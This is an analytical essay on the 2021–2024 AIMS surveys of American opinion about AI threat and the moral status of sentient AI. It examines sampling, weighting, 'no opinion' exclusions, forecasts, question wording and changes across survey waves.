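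## Perceived threat and moral concern: the AIMS survey

In November and December 2021, researchers at the Sentience Institute ran the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked Americans about "robots/AIs", defined as "intelligent entities built by humans" that "may exist now or in the future". The examples given were "robots, virtual copies of human brains, or computer programs that solve problems", a broader and more speculative category than the programs in Pew's definition. Many of the questions were about *sentient* robots/AIs, with sentience defined as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences ...".

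AIMS covered the threat that AI might pose to people and the harm that people might do to it. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous, that it could suffer, both, or neither, so the results on one subject don't show what people think about the other.

### The sample

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the answers of 1,232 American adults. Ipsos recruited them to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The paper describes the sample as nationally representative, but it is a quota sample, whereas Pew recruits its respondents at random.

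The researchers preregistered the survey, filing their hypotheses, predictions and methods with a public registry before collecting data. This makes it harder to change the analysis afterwards to suit the results. They amended the plan in December 2021, while the survey was running, because some kinds of respondent were hard to find and they needed to recruit for longer. The stated reason is ordinary, and there is no sign that they extended the survey to get the results they wanted.

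Recruitment still left the sample unbalanced on income and education, so the weights had to correct more than usual. Unequal weights make estimates less precise because the results depend more on the respondents with the largest weights. The design effect, which measures this loss, was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents gave about as much precision as 1,232/1.308 ≈ 942 equally weighted ones. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/942), or about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 without the weights.

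### Harm by AI

Respondents rated how much they agreed that robots/AIs may be harmful "to me personally", "to people in the USA" and "to future generations of people". Pauketat and colleagues found that 64% agreed about people in the United States and 69% about future generations, with weaker agreement about personal harm.

Part of this difference follows from how large each group is and when its members live. Someone who expects AI to put one in ten Americans out of work can agree that it may harm people in the USA but doubt that they will be among those harmed. Future generations are a larger group still, and they will live with AI as it develops, while a respondent of 70 may reasonably expect to die before the worst harm occurs.

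Optimism about oneself probably adds to the gap. People tend to think that misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others, and they often see environmental dangers as worse for distant people than for themselves. The researchers adapted the three statements from work on environmental threats. But they didn't ask respondents for reasons, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from this optimism and how much from sound reasoning about larger groups.

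The statements are also easy to agree with. "May be harmful" covers even a small chance of a small harm, and the 64% and 69% include people who only somewhat agreed. In Pew's survey, a much smaller share, 37%, were more concerned than excited, partly because Pew made people weigh their worries against their hopes. The AIMS statements also didn't mention extinction or any other scale of harm, so they measure perceived threat rather than belief in catastrophic risk.

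A year before ChatGPT, 58% of respondents also supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs, and 80% agreed that robots/AIs should be subservient to humans. Global bans on AI-enhanced humans (63%) and robot-human hybrids (65%) had even more support than the sentience ban, which suggests a general dislike of blurring the line between people and machines.

Pauketat and colleagues found that support for the three bans rose with perceived threat but had no correlation with moral consideration of sentient AI. Most supporters were therefore probably more worried about people than about AI, though a ban on sentient AI could also appeal to someone who wants to protect AI from suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness earlier in 2021, and his proposal partly inspired the researchers' questions about bans.

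### Harm to AI

Seventy-five per cent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count morally. Given the margin of error, 48% is too close to half to show that supporters were a minority among people with an opinion. The researchers didn't define "moral circle" for respondents, and they accept that some may have misunderstood it.

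Support was highest for protecting sentient AI from cruelty and lower for larger commitments. According to Pauketat and colleagues, 82% agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them, and 68% agreed that it is wrong to physically damage them without their consent. Fifty-nine per cent supported welfare standards, but only 37% supported legal rights. Few were willing to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AI. Unlike opposing sadism, which requires nothing of a respondent, granting legal rights could restrict what people do with machines they own.

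Since 80% wanted AI to be subservient, many people must have wanted both subservience and respect. These views are compatible, because the statement about subservience covered all robots/AIs while the one about respect covered only sentient ones, and because a person can believe in treating servants respectfully.

Respondents gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment than to sentient AI. They were also less likely to have an opinion about sentient AI. About 4% chose "no opinion" on the questions about animals and 5% on those about the environment, compared with 17% on the questions about how to treat sentient AI.

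Owning a robot or an AI device made no significant difference to moral consideration, but exposure to stories and information about AI, from science fiction to academic papers, predicted higher scores on five of the six measures. This fits a period when few people had talked with a capable chatbot. However, people who already sympathised with robots may have sought out more stories about them.

### When people expected sentient AI

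*Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports that 42% of respondents were not sure whether sentient AI was possible, while 35% thought it was and 24% thought it was not. Eighteen per cent thought that some existing AI was sentient, six months before a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA was.

The same people gave more definite answers to other questions. On average, they put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 60%. Their median guess for how many years it would take was 10. That figure excludes people who said it would never happen and counts those who thought it already had as zero, so it doesn't show when a typical American expected sentient AI. Respondents who were "not sure" on the first question still had to give numbers on the later ones, which made their opinions look firmer than they were.

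### The people with no opinion

The published percentages for the statements exclude everyone who chose "no opinion". Multiplying a published figure by the proportion of respondents who had an opinion gives the share of everyone asked. For the ban on sentience, 16.86% had no opinion, so the published 57.68% support is about 48% of the full sample (57.68% × 0.8314).

| Statement | Agreed, of those with an opinion | No opinion | Agreed, of everyone asked |
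|---|---|---|---|
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% | 14% | 69% |
| AIs may harm future generations | 69% | 10% | 63% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | about 17% | about 62% |
| There should be a global ban on developing AI sentience | 58% | 17% | 48% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | about 17% | about 40% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% | 14% | 32% |
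| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 30% | 12% | 27% |

*The figures for respect and the moral circle use the average rate of "no opinion" across the six questions on treatment.*

Excluding people with no opinion is legitimate, and the researchers disclose it. But "most Americans supported a ban" is true only of Americans with an opinion. Just under half of everyone asked supported one. The exclusion has less effect on the result for perceived threat to future generations, because fewer people had no opinion on that question.

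For their combined scores, however, Pauketat and colleagues counted "no opinion" as the midpoint of a seven-point scale. This keeps everyone in the sample but treats people who have never thought about the matter as neutral.

### Predictions that were too low

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted a range for the result of each of 77 questions and expected 80% of the ranges to be right. About 62 results should then have fallen inside the ranges, but Pauketat reports that 53 did. Of the other 24 results, 18 were above the predicted range and 6 were below it. The report concludes that respondents showed more moral consideration for sentient AI than the researchers had expected.

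The four researchers who made predictions defined agreement differently. Two counted "somewhat agree" as agreement, as the published results do, while the other two counted only the stronger answers. The report uses only the predictions based on the same definition as its results.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predicted five of the results in March 2022, before publication. Between 30 and 47 people forecast each one. They came close on threat to future generations (a median forecast of 66%, against a result of 69%) and on whether sentient AI is possible (39% against 35%). But they underestimated support for the ban (24% against 58%), support for legal rights (15% against 37%) and the share who would call AI welfare one of the most important social issues (4% against 30%). Adding back the people with no opinion narrows these last three gaps, but each stays above 15 points.

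The forecasters may have underestimated how sympathetic ordinary people are towards AI, or how readily people agree with statements in surveys. The result on AI welfare favours the second explanation, because it seems unlikely that over a quarter of Americans really considered the welfare of AI one of the most important issues in the world. In the British tracker's summer 2022 wave, a few months later, 2% of respondents put data and AI among the country's most important issues. The American respondents, unlike the British, did not have to choose between issues.

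### Objections to the results

AIMS was vulnerable to agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, because it consisted largely of statements to agree or disagree with, many of which favoured sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the risk that people gave the answers that seemed most respectable. They are still confident in the results as a whole because respondents also agreed with much less friendly statements, such as that AI should be subservient and may be harmful.

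This is a good reply to the worry about respectable answers, since a person trying to appear kind to robots would be unlikely to demand their subservience, but it does little to address agreement bias. Someone who agrees with everything would agree with both the friendly and the unfriendly statements, which is the same pattern the paper cites as reassurance.

Other parts of the survey provide better evidence. Agreement ranged from 30% to 82%, so respondents were not simply agreeing with whatever they read. The survey also included statements against moral concern for AI, such as that artificial beings always count for less than humans. People who agreed more with these tended to show less moral consideration of AI, whereas they would have shown more if agreement bias had dominated. The bias probably raised most of the percentages by an amount nobody can calculate from these data, but it did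 not create the differences between people.

Some of the wording was also loaded. Few people will defend "torture" or "blackmail" in any context, so a respondent who condemns the torture of a sentient AI may be reacting more to the word than to the AI. The paper acknowledges this and calls for research on it. The survey's less emotive questions, on legal rights and welfare standards, are more reliable evidence.

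Another objection is that a long questionnaire about sentient AI implies that such a thing is possible. A sceptic might agree that sentient AIs deserve respect only in the sense that unicorns would if they existed. The researchers preferred direct statements to hypotheticals because they wanted to repeat the same wording for years, and what counts as hypothetical may change. They offered "no opinion" partly so that sceptics would not have to agree or disagree. But the published percentages exclude everyone who chose that option, which makes support look higher than it would if those sceptics were counted.

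Finally, the sponsor has a stake in the subject. Pauketat and colleagues discuss in their report which policies advocates for sentient AI should pursue. When announcing the 2023 results, the Sentience Institute quoted Pauketat as saying that the public wants more safety and caution than the AI industry shows. Publishing the predictions, data and analysis code makes unwelcome results difficult to hide, but it doesn't remove the sponsor's influence over the choice and wording of the questions. Most of the objections above concern that choice and wording.

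### What changed in later waves

The researchers repeated the main survey in April and May 2023 with 1,169 new respondents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared the results with those from 2021 on 93 questions and composite scores. With so many comparisons, four or five would usually look significant by chance alone, so they applied a correction. Nine changes remained significant after the correction. Perceived threat rose, as did the belief that current AI can think analytically and the estimated chance of sentient AI within 100 years.

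Attitudes to the treatment of AI changed less. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect slipped from 75% to 71%, and support for legal rights was almost unchanged at 38%. Neither change was statistically significant. Concern for particular kinds of AI tended to rise, but the increase was significant only for animal-like companion robots. Pauketat (2026) nevertheless writes in *2025 End of Year Summary* that moral concern for AI welfare "significantly increased" between the two waves. She is summarising a later paper, which may be based on tests of fewer or broader measures, but the increase looks small either way.

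Respondents' median estimate of the time until sentient AI fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 in 2023, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers had also changed how people entered their answers. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did, and in 2023 the codes were reversed. A careless respondent who typed 0 to mean "now" would have been left out of the 2021 median but would have lowered the 2023 one. Such mistakes could account for some of the apparent drop.

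A supplementary survey in mid-2023 is a poor comparison with 2021, even where it reused questions, because Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis removed the word "sentient" from many statements and built the questionnaire around AI's dangers instead of its moral status. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), they found that people who saw more risk in AI tended to care less about how people treat it, and they write that each wave has linked caution with lower moral consideration. In the 2021 report, though, caution did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AI, only with lower concern about its future welfare. The first wave therefore gives little support to the plausible idea that fear of AI reduces sympathy for it.

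The longest published comparison is for the ban on developing sentience, support for which rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in November and December 2024, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). The total rise of 8 points is larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5 points, but each step on its own could be due to chance. The rise was gradual, unlike the jump in concern that Pew recorded in 2023. Some of it may come from better recruitment, since the later samples needed much less weighting than the first.

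Belief in sentient AI hardly changed over the same three years, despite the release of ChatGPT. In 2021, 18% of respondents thought sentient AI already existed and 35% thought it was possible. In 2024, the figures were 17% and 35%.

In 2024 the researchers also gave the survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that academics use to recruit volunteers. Of these, 57% supported the ban, 9 points fewer than in the Ipsos sample at the same time. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI, but these differences did not explain most of the gap in attitudes. Changing the recruiter could therefore shift measured support for the ban by as much as it rose between 2021 and 2024. AIMS used the same recruitment method for its main waves, so its trend is more reliable than its estimate of support in any single year.

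The level of support for a ban also depends on the question. In a separate survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public rated whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience. Their average answer was −0.13 on a scale centred on zero, and the median was zero. AIMS respondents had already answered many other questions about sentient AI, and the statement they rated began "I support a global ban", which may have made agreement easier.
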